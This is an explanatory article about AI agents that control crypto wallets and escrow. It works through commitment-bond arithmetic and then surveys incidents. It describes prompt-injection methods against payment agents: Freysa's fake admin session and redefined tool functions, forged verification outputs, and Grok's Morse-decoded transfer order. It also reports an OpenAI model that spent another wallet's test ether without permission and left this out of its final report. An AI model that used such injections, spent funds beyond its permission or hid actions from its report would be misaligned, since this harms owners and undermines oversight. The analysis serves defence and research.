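# Language-model agents making binding commitments through blockchain wallets and escrow

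## What a wallet, a smart contract and an escrow can bind an agent to

An AI agent here means a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as by sending a payment, without a person approving each step. Since 2024, developers have given such agents accounts on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together and none can rewrite alone. Agents have traded tokens and paid for services, and in some systems they have locked up money as security for their dealings with other agents. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes the best-known early case, Terminal of Truths, an agent whose promotion of a joke token raised the value of its wallet's holdings above one million dollars.

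The idea that software agents might bind themselves predates these systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) listed reputation, delegation to a trusted authority, contracts and hardware as possible means. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) predicts that software commitment devices will be more fruitful in the short term than legal contracts or public announcements, because nobody knows how reliably agents would respond to those. Two agents with no reason to trust each other might still cooperate if a program held a deposit from each. Whether this works depends on what the program controls and whose later choices it limits.

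### Keys and accounts

A blockchain account is a balance recorded under an address. On Ethereum, a blockchain widely used for programs of this kind, the holder of an ordinary account controls it with a private key, a secret number 64 hexadecimal characters long. Software derives a public key from the private key and an address from the public key, and nobody can feasibly reverse the calculation. To move money, the holder uses the private key to sign an instruction, such as "send 5 ether from this address to that one". Anyone can check that the signature matches the address without learning the private key.

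Ethereum's developer documentation, in *Ethereum accounts*, points out that the coins never leave the ledger; what a person holds is the key. One consequence matters a good deal for commitments. The network cannot tell an owner from a thief, or an agent from the owner who set it up, if both have the same key. An agent that announces it will leave its money untouched has therefore promised very little while its owner keeps a copy. (The documentation reserves the word "wallet" for the application through which people use an account. Writers on agents mostly mean the account itself, and the word has that meaning here.)

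### Smart contracts and escrow

The other kind of account is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that has its own balance and no private key. It moves that balance only as its code allows. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* gives example code for a cupcake vending machine. The purchase function rejects a transaction unless the buyer has sent at least one ether per cupcake and enough cupcakes remain. The refill function works only for the address that created the machine.

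Whether a smart contract binds its maker depends on the rules in its code. Code on Ethereum is hard to remove and its effects are irreversible, and this is equally true of a line that lets one address withdraw all the money. Other rules spread control among several people. A multisignature contract can require three of five named keyholders to sign before it releases funds.

An escrow is money that a third party or a smart contract holds until a stated condition determines who receives it. Ethereum's general page on *smart contracts* gives one of the simplest cases, a fund for a child that pays out nothing before a set date. The program can check the date by itself, but not whether a translation is good or a hotel kept the room.

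### From a tool call to an irreversible transfer

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools. When the model outputs a tool's name with suitable arguments, such as a recipient and an amount, the software around the model runs the tool. Coinbase's AgentKit supplies wallet tools of this sort, as do the blockchain extensions of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes how the LangChain extensions turn reading a balance and submitting a transaction into functions that the model can call much as it calls a web search.

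When the agent makes a call to send money, the software fills in a transaction with the recipient, the amount, a limit on fees and a serial number that stops anyone from executing the same instruction twice. It then signs the transaction with the private key and broadcasts it. A validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, places the transaction in a block, which the network later treats as final. After that, according to Ethereum's page on *Transactions*, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could alter it.

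The network checks the signature and the balance but not the reason for the payment, so a payment based on a model's misreading of a request goes through in the same way as a correct one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security and privacy in blockchain agents, lists among the main risks that the user's intent gets lost and the loss is permanent. LangChain adds no protection. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, but Marino and Juels find no counterpart on a blockchain, with one partial exception: the issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value (usually one US dollar), can freeze or confiscate them. A stablecoin deposit is therefore locked against the parties to a deal but not against the issuer.

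### Restricting an agent, paying a seller, making a commitment

Signatures and contracts serve at least three different relationships, which descriptions of agent systems often conflate. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a design for purchases that agents make on someone's behalf and that may need refunding, contains two of them. The owner (the "principal") caps what the agent may spend, and a contract applies the cap to the agent's wallet. The agent picks an offer and signs a payment. The money then stays in escrow until an operator checks the seller's order system and either releases the money to the seller or returns it.

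The cap is between the owner and the agent. It limits the damage from a bad decision by the model, but the owner can ordinarily raise it, and it gives the seller no assurance. Escrow makes payment safer for both buyer and seller, because the seller knows that the money exists and the buyer knows that it has not yet been paid out. But the seller has little at risk, since a seller who fails to deliver only forgoes the fee.

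An agent commits itself to a counterparty only if something constrains or penalises a choice it has yet to make. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes a standard for insuring agents' work, separates this kind of commitment from payment. The client's fee goes into an escrow vault, and if the job involves handling the client's money, the provider also posts its own collateral before receiving that money. The paper compares this collateral to the performance bonds that building contractors provide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly assigns the approval of irreversible transactions to the organisation that deploys an agent, and lists commitment devices separately, as infrastructure that agents share.

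An owner's restriction on an agent can become a commitment. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer's representative who is authorized to pay at most $16,000 for a house, by directors who cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows all this, the limit binds the negotiation as well as the representative. An agent's spending cap would do the same only if the other side could inspect it and the owner could not lift it in time. A cap that the owner can change with one message would not have this effect, however strictly the software applies it to the model.

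### When a commitment changes what the other side does

In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At any price above $16,000, he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

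The bet works only if the seller sees and understands it and the buyer cannot cancel it alone. If the seller does not understand it, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. A public blockchain helps because anyone can read a contract's code and balance, though they may not grasp what the code permits. Schelling noticed that the seller might still offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A smart contract with no release function prevents this because nobody can release the buyer, which is perhaps the strongest argument for using code. If an administrator holds a key that can release the buyer, the seller can make the same offer to the administrator.

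The event that triggers the penalty must also be observable. Schelling's example is bribing a voter in a secret ballot. The briber cannot see the vote, so he can only make payment depend on whether the election is won. A smart contract has the same problem when its code can read a delivery timestamp but not the quality of what was delivered.

An agent's stake must exceed what it could gain by cheating. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) applies this to a traffic game in which cars receive recommended moves. It suggests that a player commit to destroy an amount greater than 1 if it departs from the recommendation.

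When a language model puts down a deposit, the money usually belongs to its owner, a further complication that the theory assumes away. The deposit influences the model's choice only to the extent that the model gives weight to the owner's loss, and contract code cannot guarantee that it will. Researchers have begun to test this by offering models side-payment contracts, which move points between players according to what they do.

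### How large a bond has to be

Suppose two agents each have one unit of computing budget. Each can keep it, or spend it on a report that is worth two units to the other. If both spend, each ends with 2. If both keep, each has 1. An agent that keeps its unit while the other spends ends with 3 and leaves the other with nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with spending as cooperation and keeping as defection. One agent's payoffs are:

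| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An agent's payoff is exactly 1 higher if it defects, whatever the other agent does. If both agents follow this reasoning, each gets 1, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

Now let each lock a bond of size *d* in a contract, on top of the budget. An agent that defects forfeits the bond with probability *q*. An agent that cooperates may also forfeit it, through somebody's mistake, with probability *f*. Defection still gains 1 but costs *qd* on average, while cooperation costs *fd*. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

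(*q* − *f*)*d* > 1.

If the contract punishes defectors nine times in ten and wrongly punishes cooperators one time in ten, then *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and the bond must exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. With *d* = 2, cooperating with a cooperator yields 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. Against a defector, cooperation yields −0.2 on average and defection yields −0.8, so cooperation is the better choice in both cases.

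A bond of exactly 1.25 would leave an agent indifferent between keeping and breaking its commitment, so some margin is needed. If the true rate of wrongful forfeiture were 0.2 instead of 0.1, for instance, the bond would have to exceed 1.43. *Refundable Deposits* (2026), a study of deposits in games that repeat a fixed number of times, finds the same fragility in its cheapest schemes, where cooperation is only just preferable and a small error in the assumed payoffs can undo it.

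A bond can be too large. If the contract destroys forfeited bonds, two cooperating agents each expect 2 − *fd*, where *d* is the bond and *f* is the chance of losing it wrongly. With *f* = 0.1, this falls below 1, the payoff from mutual defection without a contract, once *d* passes 10, so a careful agent would decline to sign. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for verifying neural-network computations, places the same kind of condition on its deposits, requiring the reward for honest work to cover the cost of the work plus the expected wrongful penalty. Rare inspection also raises the bond needed to deter defection. In one of *TAO*'s examples, challenges and audits together reach 5 per cent of computations and almost never miss a fraud in those they reach, so the chance of catching one is 4.995 per cent. At that rate, even with no false alarms, the two agents would each need a bond of just over 20,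 about ten times what each earns from cooperating.

The last case is a contract whose code cannot detect the action at all. It can return every bond, keep every bond or choose at random, but it has to treat cooperators and defectors alike. Then *q* = *f*, the left side of the inequality is zero, and no bond is large enough. Raising *d* from 2 to 2 million makes the arrangement more expensive without making defection less attractive. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) gives a matching threshold for an escrow in which buyer and seller can wager on the outcome of a dispute. The escrow can strongly guarantee honest behaviour if and only if the arbiter errs less than half the time, although an arbiter that flips a coin is enough under a weaker notion of security.

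A contract can avoid the problem when the action is itself a payment. Suppose each agent, instead of writing a report, decides whether to send its unit of money through a contract that doubles it for the other. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies commitments of the form "I do what you do". Both agents deposit their money and submit such a rule, and a coordinating contract looks for a pair of actions consistent with both rules. Two pairs qualify, both sending and both keeping, and the agents agree that the first is better. An agent that switches to "always keep" leaves only the second pair consistent and gets 1 instead of 2. Neither agent can be exploited, because no money moves until the rules are compatible. The contract carries out the actions itself, so it doesn't need to detect cheating.

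### Why a contract needs an oracle

Most of what agents might buy from each other is not a payment, so a contract for it depends on an outside report. Thousands of computers on a blockchain run the same contract code and must arrive at the same result. If the code fetched an exchange rate from a website, one computer might read 3 and another, a moment later, 7, and they would no longer agree on the shared ledger. Contracts therefore compute only with data already on the chain, as Collins explains in *Oracles*. An oracle is a service that obtains an outside fact and writes it to the chain in a transaction, so that every computer reads the same record.

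The record may still be false. Collins gives a sample contract that accepts an answer when two of three appointed reporters agree, and other systems make reporters deposit money and penalise those who depart from the majority. Such penalties do not stop reporters from copying each other or following the majority without checking. The oracle's mistakes determine *q* and *f* in the bond calculation. The incentive to bribe an oracle also grows with the sums that depend on it, so a bigger bond deters cheating but also makes a false report more valuable to buy.

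In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, the contract can hold the buyer's money by itself, but it pays or refunds based on the operator's report about fulfilment. An arbiter to hear challenges is optional. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* treats this dependence on outside information as a general limit, stating that smart contracts cannot be used where there is no reliable digital connection to the relevant facts.

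## Freysa: an agent told never to release its prize money

In the Freysa game, an outside report from a language model determined whether a smart contract made a payment. The game opened on 22 November 2024 on Base, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Anyone could pay to send a message to an agent called Freysa, which the developers had instructed never to approve a transfer from a pool of ether. A player who got it to approve one would receive the whole pool, and the game would end.

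### The rules

The developers published the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before any user's message. In it they told the model that it controlled a wallet, that users would try to get money out of it, and that it must "under no circumstances" approve a transfer. They also told it that it would fail if it decided to send the money, "regardless of anything that is said". The model had two tools, approveTransfer and rejectTransfer. Calling approveTransfer made the contract pay the pool to the sender of the latest message. Starlog's *Freysa*, an unofficial summary of the project's code repository, describes no human review, second signature or output filter between that call and the payment.

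The first message cost $10, and each message raised the price of the next by 0.78 per cent, up to a cap of $4,500. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 70 per cent of every fee went into the prize pool. Starlog gives the remaining rules. Messages could be up to 1,000 characters long, and the model saw earlier players' messages as well as the new one. After 1,500 messages, a timer would start, and the game would end without a winner if nobody sent a message for an hour. The last player would then get 10 per cent of the pool, and all players would share the rest in proportion to the number of messages they had sent.

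The fee schedule did little to discourage a player with a good idea. The pool began at about $3,000, so a $10 attempt was initially worth making, on average, for anyone with better than a 1-in-300 chance of success. As fees accumulated, that threshold moved towards 1 in 90. (When a fee grows by 0.78 per cent each time, the total paid approaches 1/0.0078, or about 128, times the current fee, and the pool's 70 per cent share is about 90 times the fee.) The threshold would have stayed near 1 in 90 until the fee reached its cap. After that, the prize would have kept growing while the fee stayed the same.

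### The message that won

A week after the opening, 195 players had sent 482 messages. The last message, from a player called p0pular.eth, won 13.19 ether, then worth about $47,000. In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Willison (2024) found a log in the site's source code that he thinks is the winning conversation.

In most of the failed messages in the log, players tried to argue the model out of the rule. One player reasoned that deciding to approve a transfer was different from approving it. Someone, possibly the same player, also asked the model to call approveTransfer "symbolically", arguing that a game nobody could win would prove nothing. Freysa rejected these arguments with long metaphors about dancing.

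The winner gave the model a false description of its tools without challenging the rule. The message first imitated the end of the conversation and the start of a new session in an administrator's terminal, where the model was to output only a tool call. It then described approveTransfer as the function for receiving money and rejectTransfer as the function for sending it. Finally, the player offered to contribute $100. Under those descriptions, approving the contribution would bring in money the treasury needed and comply with the rule. The model called approveTransfer, and the contract paid out the pool.

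The developers had forbidden the model to approve transfers, but the model had to work out from text which call would do that, so an attacker could redefine the call by supplying text too. Willison attributes the win to this redefinition. But the fake session boundary may also have reduced the influence of the earlier refusals, and the demand for a bare tool call left no room for the usual polite refusal. A single success doesn't show which of these mattered, and finding out would require rerunning the attack with parts of the message removed.

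The Decoder is wrong that fees reached $4,500 and that a message cost $418.93 on average. The fee was capped at $4,500, but would have reached that only at about the 788th message. Willison puts the final price at $444.36. If the 482 messages had cost $418.93 on average, they would have brought in about $202,000, and the pool's 70 per cent share would have been three times the actual prize. The average works out at roughly $110, and $418.93 is close to the scheduled price of the final message, about $420. Dollar amounts vary a little between sources, probably because players paid in ether. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, classes the payout as an unauthorised transfer and a financial loss. But the rules promised the pool to whoever got Freysa to release it, and the players had paid to try.

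### What lay in the prompt and what lay in code

Only the ban on paying out was in the prompt. Software collected the fees, raised the price, divided the money and sent the prize to the winner. The winner relied on this software and didn't have to defeat it.

The ban was therefore an instruction from the developers to their own model, not a commitment to anyone, and it held only as long as the model followed it. The contract is a better candidate for a commitment, since it promised players that a successful message would win them the pool. How firmly it bound the developers depends on whether they kept a key that could empty the pool before anyone won. *Freysa*, an early 2025 newsletter article by onchainlu, describes an arrangement in which isolated hardware generates and holds the keys, so that even the developers cannot use them, and several committee members must approve any update. The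 article came after the first game, so it doesn't settle what the developers could have done in November 2024, though they did let the winner have the money.

Someone had to judge whether to pay the prize, and in this game the model did. A contract that forbade every outward transfer would have withstood all 482 messages, but it could never have paid the prize, and nobody who read the code would have spent $10 on a message. A list of approved recipients would have had the same defect, because nobody knew in advance who would win. If the developers had asked a person to confirm the payout, the players would have tried to persuade that person. An ordinary payment agent is easier to protect, because its owner can usually name in advance some recipients or amounts that are never acceptable.

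### Later rounds and other paid challenges

The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* describes several later versions of the game. For Act II, the developers kept much the same task but capped the fee at $20, because the high prices of the first round had scared people off. A player won $12,920 in a similar way. In Act III the developers hid the system prompt at first and revealed it gradually over seven days. Players had five messages in which to make the agent say "I love you", and the winner took $20,843.

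Two writing contests followed. The winner of one, the Meme Engine, collected $15,632 after submitting the words "RUBBER DUCKY SQUEAK SQUEAK" as a system command, which according to Alea Research triggered the game's test framework. The other, Encyclopedia Galactica, paid $6,842, bringing the total for the five rounds to just over $103,000. Alea Research also describes a "guardian" layer that screened messages for manipulation. If it was already running during the Meme Engine, it didn't block the winning message. Act IV, in February 2025, dropped the guarded wallet. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* reports that more than 1,200 AI "twins" of the players competed for influence on a private social network, with over $200,000 at stake.

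The company Stormrae ran a much larger game of the original kind, King Arthur, on the Solana blockchain. According to its press release, *Stormrae Hosts Record Breaking Solana-Based AI Challenge With 15,000 Participants* (The Defiant, 2026), 14,959 players sent 64,526 prompts. Five players succeeded and shared more than $28,000. As with Freysa, 70 per cent of what players paid went into the pool. King Arthur had one success per 12,905 prompts, against one in 482 for Freysa, but this doesn't establish that it was 27 times as robust, because the release gives neither the model nor the price of a prompt, and players write more casual prompts when prompts are cheap.

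Nethermind's *Teeception* (2024) comes closer to a bond. In this game, a defender writes a prompt for an agent and puts up a bounty, which the agent controls from inside isolated hardware. Attackers pay for each attempt. The defender earns 20 per cent of their fees and gets the bounty back if nobody breaks the prompt before a deadline. The defender is therefore betting that the prompt will hold, and cannot withdraw the bounty when attackers get close to breaking it. The project's description gives no results.

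### What 481 failures and one success show

One failure in 482 looks like a guard that works 99.8 per cent of the time. For a guard that loses everything at its first mistake, this is poor. If each message has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the pool survives *n* messages with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the model has a 1 in 482 chance of failing on each message, its chance of surviving 482 messages is 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of lasting through 1,500 messages, when Freysa's timer would have started, it could fail on no more than about one message in 29,000.

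Even this overstates the agent's reliability, because the attempts were not independent. Players could read the system prompt and the earlier failures before paying for their own message, and the prize grew as they learned. An attacker who can study 481 refusals is in a much better position than the first player was. But the refusals also stayed in the model's context, which may have encouraged it to keep refusing. The winning message pretended to start a new session, which would make sense as a way to counter that effect.

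Larger contests have produced far more successful attacks. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan hosted a challenge named after the UK's AI Security Institute, and nearly 2,000 people took part. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, reports that they made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents for bounties of $171,000, and that about 62,000 attempts, or roughly 3.4 per cent, succeeded. Zou et al. (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, analysed the results and found that successful attacks often worked on other agents too, and that more capable models were hardly more robust.

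### The same attacks with and without a check in code

Whatever model played Freysa in 2024, its failure says little about the models of 2026. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested 14 of these, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on messages from another paid contest. Between March and August 2026, people had competed for $6,500 by trying to talk a payment agent into forbidden transfers. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attacks in a simulated bank under two conditions. In one, every transfer that the model requested went ahead. In the other, a program first compared the request with a written policy and refused it if the policy did not allow it. (Uchibeke's company develops this kind of check.)

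Three of the contest's five levels allowed payments to only some recipients. At these levels, a payment reached a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs with the model alone and in none of 69,297 runs with the check. A correctly written program that compares a name with a list should produce that zero. But 25,370 of the runs with the check still included a permitted payment, which shows that the program did not prevent forbidden payments by blocking every payment.

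The rate for the models alone was low, at about 0.18 per cent, and five of the 14 made no forbidden payment. But the attackers had written their messages for a different agent and could not adapt them to these models, whereas Freysa's players could adapt to the agent they were attacking. A single contestant's session accounts for 67 of the 140 successes.

The most productive trick, like the one that beat Freysa, was to falsify a fact that the model needed to apply its rule, rather than challenge the rule itself. In 103 of the attacks, the contestant forged the output of a verification tool to make it look as though the agent had already checked and approved the recipient. These attacks produced 112 of the 140 forbidden payments, nearly all of them when the model received the whole conversation and not just its last message. They worked on seven of the 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and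 Kimi K3, and failed on the rest, including GPT-6 Astra and the three Claude models. They could not fool the check because it read the actual recipient from the request and ignored the conversation.

No attack at these levels beat more than five models, which seems to conflict with the wide transfer that Zou et al. found. The two contests used different models and counted different outcomes, so both findings may be right. Either way, an owner who changes models to escape one known attack can't be sure the new model will resist the next attack.

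The contest's hardest level happens to test the contract that forbids every outward transfer, and nobody claimed its $5,000 prize. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), an earlier paper on the live contest, compares 0 successes in 879 attempts under a restrictive policy with a success rate of 74.6 per cent under a permissive one. The comparison shows that the program enforced what its author wrote, but it is a poor measure of how much protection a useful agent gets. *APort Vault* counts payments at the most permissive level as correct behaviour because the policy there allows any recipient, and no message could have won at the hardest level.

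At the hardest level, the prompt told the model to call the transfer tool and promised that a guard would intercept the call, which gave the model a reason to leave safety to the code. When Uchibeke removed the guard but kept the prompt, 5,362 of 22,320 runs contained a completed payment. Because the models were following their instructions, this result is little evidence of how easily they give in to persuasion. But an owner who describes a safeguard in the prompt should make sure it is running.

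*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a smaller test that used Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku, a smaller Claude model, as wallet agents. Most of the planted instructions did not work on either model, but both models proposed one harmful deposit. Software blocked it before signing by checking it against a list of approved contracts and recipients. In a separate set of 140 scripted attacks, such a list stopped 100. In the other 40, the attacker changed something on the blockchain after the software had approved the transaction and before the network executed it.

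## Agents that lost or misused funds in 2025 and 2026

The player who persuaded Freysa to pay broke no rule, because the developers had promised the money to anyone who could do it. Nobody had made such a promise in the next four incidents. An intruder probably ordered AIXBT to pay, and a stranger's message triggered the transfer from Grok's wallet. Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away after a software crash. The OpenAI model looked for somebody else's money without outside prompting.

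### AIXBT and its operators' dashboard

AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets, sent about 55 ether to a stranger on 18 March 2025. Its developers built it on Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents that have their own tokens. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) and the AI Incident Database's *RXBT* page both report the loss, which the latter puts at 55.5 ether, or about $106,200. The money was real ether from what the team called a simulation wallet, which AIXBT used to build model portfolios.

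According to the database's heavily hedged entry, the attacker got into the agent's control dashboard at 02:00 UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts telling the agent to transfer the money. The agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, also blamed a dashboard break-in and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent.

The Block was less sure, calling the incident "either a scam or an exploit" and suggesting that the attacker might have persuaded AIXBT to pay through a series of social media posts. If so, a stranger's messages misled the model, much as they had misled Freysa. If the attacker instead typed into the dashboard, the order came through the operators' own channel, and the model had no obvious way to tell that someone else had sent it. Training a model to resist tricks in strangers' messages would not help much in that case, since an agent is supposed to follow its operators' instructions.

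0rxbt had a reason to prefer the dashboard explanation. The price of AIXBT's token fell by more than 21 per cent that day, and traders would probably worry more about an agent that anyone could persuade to send money than about one stolen login. No detailed technical account had appeared when The Block reported the loss. But the team's repairs were consistent with 0rxbt's explanation, since they paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys, which would do little to stop posts from persuading the agent.

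### Lobstar Wilde and the forgotten balance

Nick Pash, whom ForkLog (2026) identifies as an OpenAI employee, built the agent Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model tools and memory files. On 20 February 2026 he gave the agent an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. ForkLog reports that he told it to turn the money into $1 million, but Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, recalls telling it to have fun and do whatever it wanted.

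Strangers soon created a token named after the agent, gave its wallet 5 per cent of the supply and arranged for the wallet to collect a fee on every trade. When somebody on X begged for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, send it to them and mock them in a post. On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token, but then sent the user all the tokens it held, about 52 million.

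Pash found no sign of an attack and traced the mistake to a crash earlier that day. The conversation included a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. Every new request included the conversation, so the provider rejected each one before it reached the model. When a conversation gets long, OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save important facts to disk and then has it summarise the conversation. The model couldn't write a summary this time because the provider was rejecting every request, and OpenClaw had no procedure for saving facts before a crash. Pash had to start a new session.

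The files that described the agent's personality and tools survived. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier conversations, which restored its habit of giving tokens to beggars. It did not relearn that it already owned tens of millions of tokens, because it had never written that to a file. After the purchase for the man with the sick uncle, it checked its balance, saw 52 million and took this to be what it had just bought. If it had also checked before buying, it could have subtracted the old balance from the new one to get the right amount. Even roughly comparing the figure with the $300 it had spent would have shown that it was about a thousand times too high.

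ForkLog repeats another explanation, from an X user called Branch, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread an unformatted number from another program and sent 52.439 million. The prices roughly fit, since 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $450 at the values people put on the transfer. But the agent emptied its wallet, which a misplaced decimal point would do only if the whole holding happened to be 1,000 times the intended gift. Pash's explanation doesn't depend on that coincidence, and he had the agent's logs. The agent's own post about the mistake is little help, because it gave the intended gift as four dollars when the man had asked for 4 SOL.

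The agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars, and Pash put it at roughly $450,000. According to ForkLog, the recipient sold the tokens for about $40,000, because there were few buyers and his own sale drove the price down. The agent could hardly have gotten much more by selling all the tokens at once, so $40,000 is the better measure of what it gave away.

Some people suspected a stunt or a fraud. A commenter on Pash's post called the episode another playbook for crypto scams, and ForkLog quotes an X user who saw it as a sign of the frauds that agents would make possible. There was a possible motive, since the transfer set off a rush of trading, every trade paid the agent a fee, and by Pash's count the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day, six times what he had put in. But neither critic offers evidence that Pash staged the transfer, and the ledger can't settle the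 question because it would show the same transfer whether the agent had blundered or followed a script.

Later that day, after mistakenly giving away its holdings, the agent paid strangers $500 each for errands, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. It turned down three people who had faked their proof. Pash mentions no escrow, so the workers apparently had to trust the agent to pay them.

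### Grok, Bankrbot and an order that nobody gave

Bankr is a service that makes cryptocurrency trades and transfers when users request them in ordinary language, for example by addressing its X account, Bankrbot. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions from the public on X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement from Bankr that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, added that nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

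On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), which relies on posts on X, the attacker posted a message that included Morse code. Grok decoded it and published the result, a plain request to Bankrbot to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated this reply as an order from the wallet's holder and made the transfer. The original message has disappeared from X, so outsiders cannot check its wording or tell what, if anything, it contained besides the Morse code.

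Decoding a puzzle is an ordinary task for a chatbot, and Bankrbot is designed to carry out transfer requests. The fault was that Bankrbot treated Grok's published text as an instruction from Grok's account. Strangers largely choose what a public chatbot writes about, and sometimes the words it uses. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but that Bankr's team lost the block when it rewrote the agent.

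The attacker may also have expanded the wallet's permissions. Bankr unlocks more transfer functions for wallets that hold a membership token. BeInCrypto reported that the attacker sent one of these tokens to Grok's wallet, while CryptoSlate reported that the wallet already held one. If BeInCrypto is right, an outsider could expand the wallet's permissions by sending it a token, without xAI's approval.

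The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), another AI-generated entry, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr said 80 per cent of the funds were returned. The remaining fifth, worth $30,000 to $40,000 at the OECD's values, was still under discussion, and CryptoSlate reports that the attacker might keep some of it as an informal bounty for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected that description and called the transfer theft. It said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details.

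On 19 May, Bankr announced a separate breach in which an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, attributed it to the same trust between Grok and Bankrbot (Bitcoinist, 2026). But Bankr had said after the first incident that it had put a stronger block on Grok's account, so Yu's explanation would mean that the block failed or the attacker got around it. One of the victims, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign of anyone else logging in to his Bankr account, which might mean that the attacker had obtained private keys. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and look for malware. This advice is consistent with leaked keys, but Bankr might also have given it without knowing the cause.

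Nobody has established the cause of the May 19 breach, so it is poor evidence about agents that obey text written by other agents. The amount stolen is also uncertain. Yu found $440,000 in three addresses that he linked to the attacker, but the attacker may have stolen more or less than that. Bankr promised to reimburse every loss.

### The OpenAI model that found a funded wallet

On 26 June 2026, a research model at OpenAI used someone else's ether to pay for a programming task. The ether had almost no market value because it existed only on Sepolia, a copy of Ethereum where developers test programs. OpenAI had asked the model, a member of its GPT-5.6 Sol family, to update a crypto-trading prototype and get it running on Sepolia. The model could deploy new contracts if it found no suitable ones. Deploying a contract there costs a fee in test ether, and the model had none.

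OpenAI described the incident on its Alignment Research Blog in a report it updated on 15 October. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company had neither provided a wallet with money in it nor allowed the model to use money from any account it came across. The model first tried services that hand out free test ether (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). When these failed, it turned to recovery phrases, which are series of words that wallet software can use to calculate private keys. Some phrases are public because developers share them for testing. The model checked 362 addresses belonging to these public phrases and found one with enough ether.

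Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning log. In it, the model considered whether using the money was ethical, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia ether was worthless. It paid the fee and reported the task finished without mentioning whose ether it had used. OpenAI discovered this 13 weeks later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

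Headlines about robbery exaggerate the importance of the money. Anyone who leaves test ether in a wallet with a published seed phrase should expect to lose it. The task also pushed the model towards spending, since it had to pay a fee to deploy a contract. OpenAI's statement, as Engadget quotes it, describes a lack of permission rather than an explicit ban. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) says the model was "not allowed" to spend from wallets it discovered, which is easy to read as an explicit ban like the one in Freysa's prompt.

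The model's reasoning is harder to excuse. It considered that it might need permission, then concluded that it could proceed without it, although it could have stopped and told OpenAI that it lacked the funds. OpenAI concluded that a model may go ahead without the owner's consent because it has decided for itself that nobody is likely to be harmed. The same reasoning might lead a model to spend funds of real value if it judged that the owner had forgotten them or would not miss them. One incident can't show how often that would happen.

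The spending's omission from the agent's final report may matter more than the spending itself, because people cannot repay or correct a transfer they don't know about. Engadget writes that the agent hid what it had done, but OpenAI said only that the final response did not disclose it, and a model can leave a step out of a summary without trying to conceal it. OpenAI has since added safeguards to keep models off the live internet in such tests and monitoring that alerts its security staff if a model reaches it.

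### Control of a key is not authorisation

A valid signature does not prove that the account's owner agreed to the payment. Because the recovery phrase had been published, anyone could sign for that account, so a signature was no evidence of permission.

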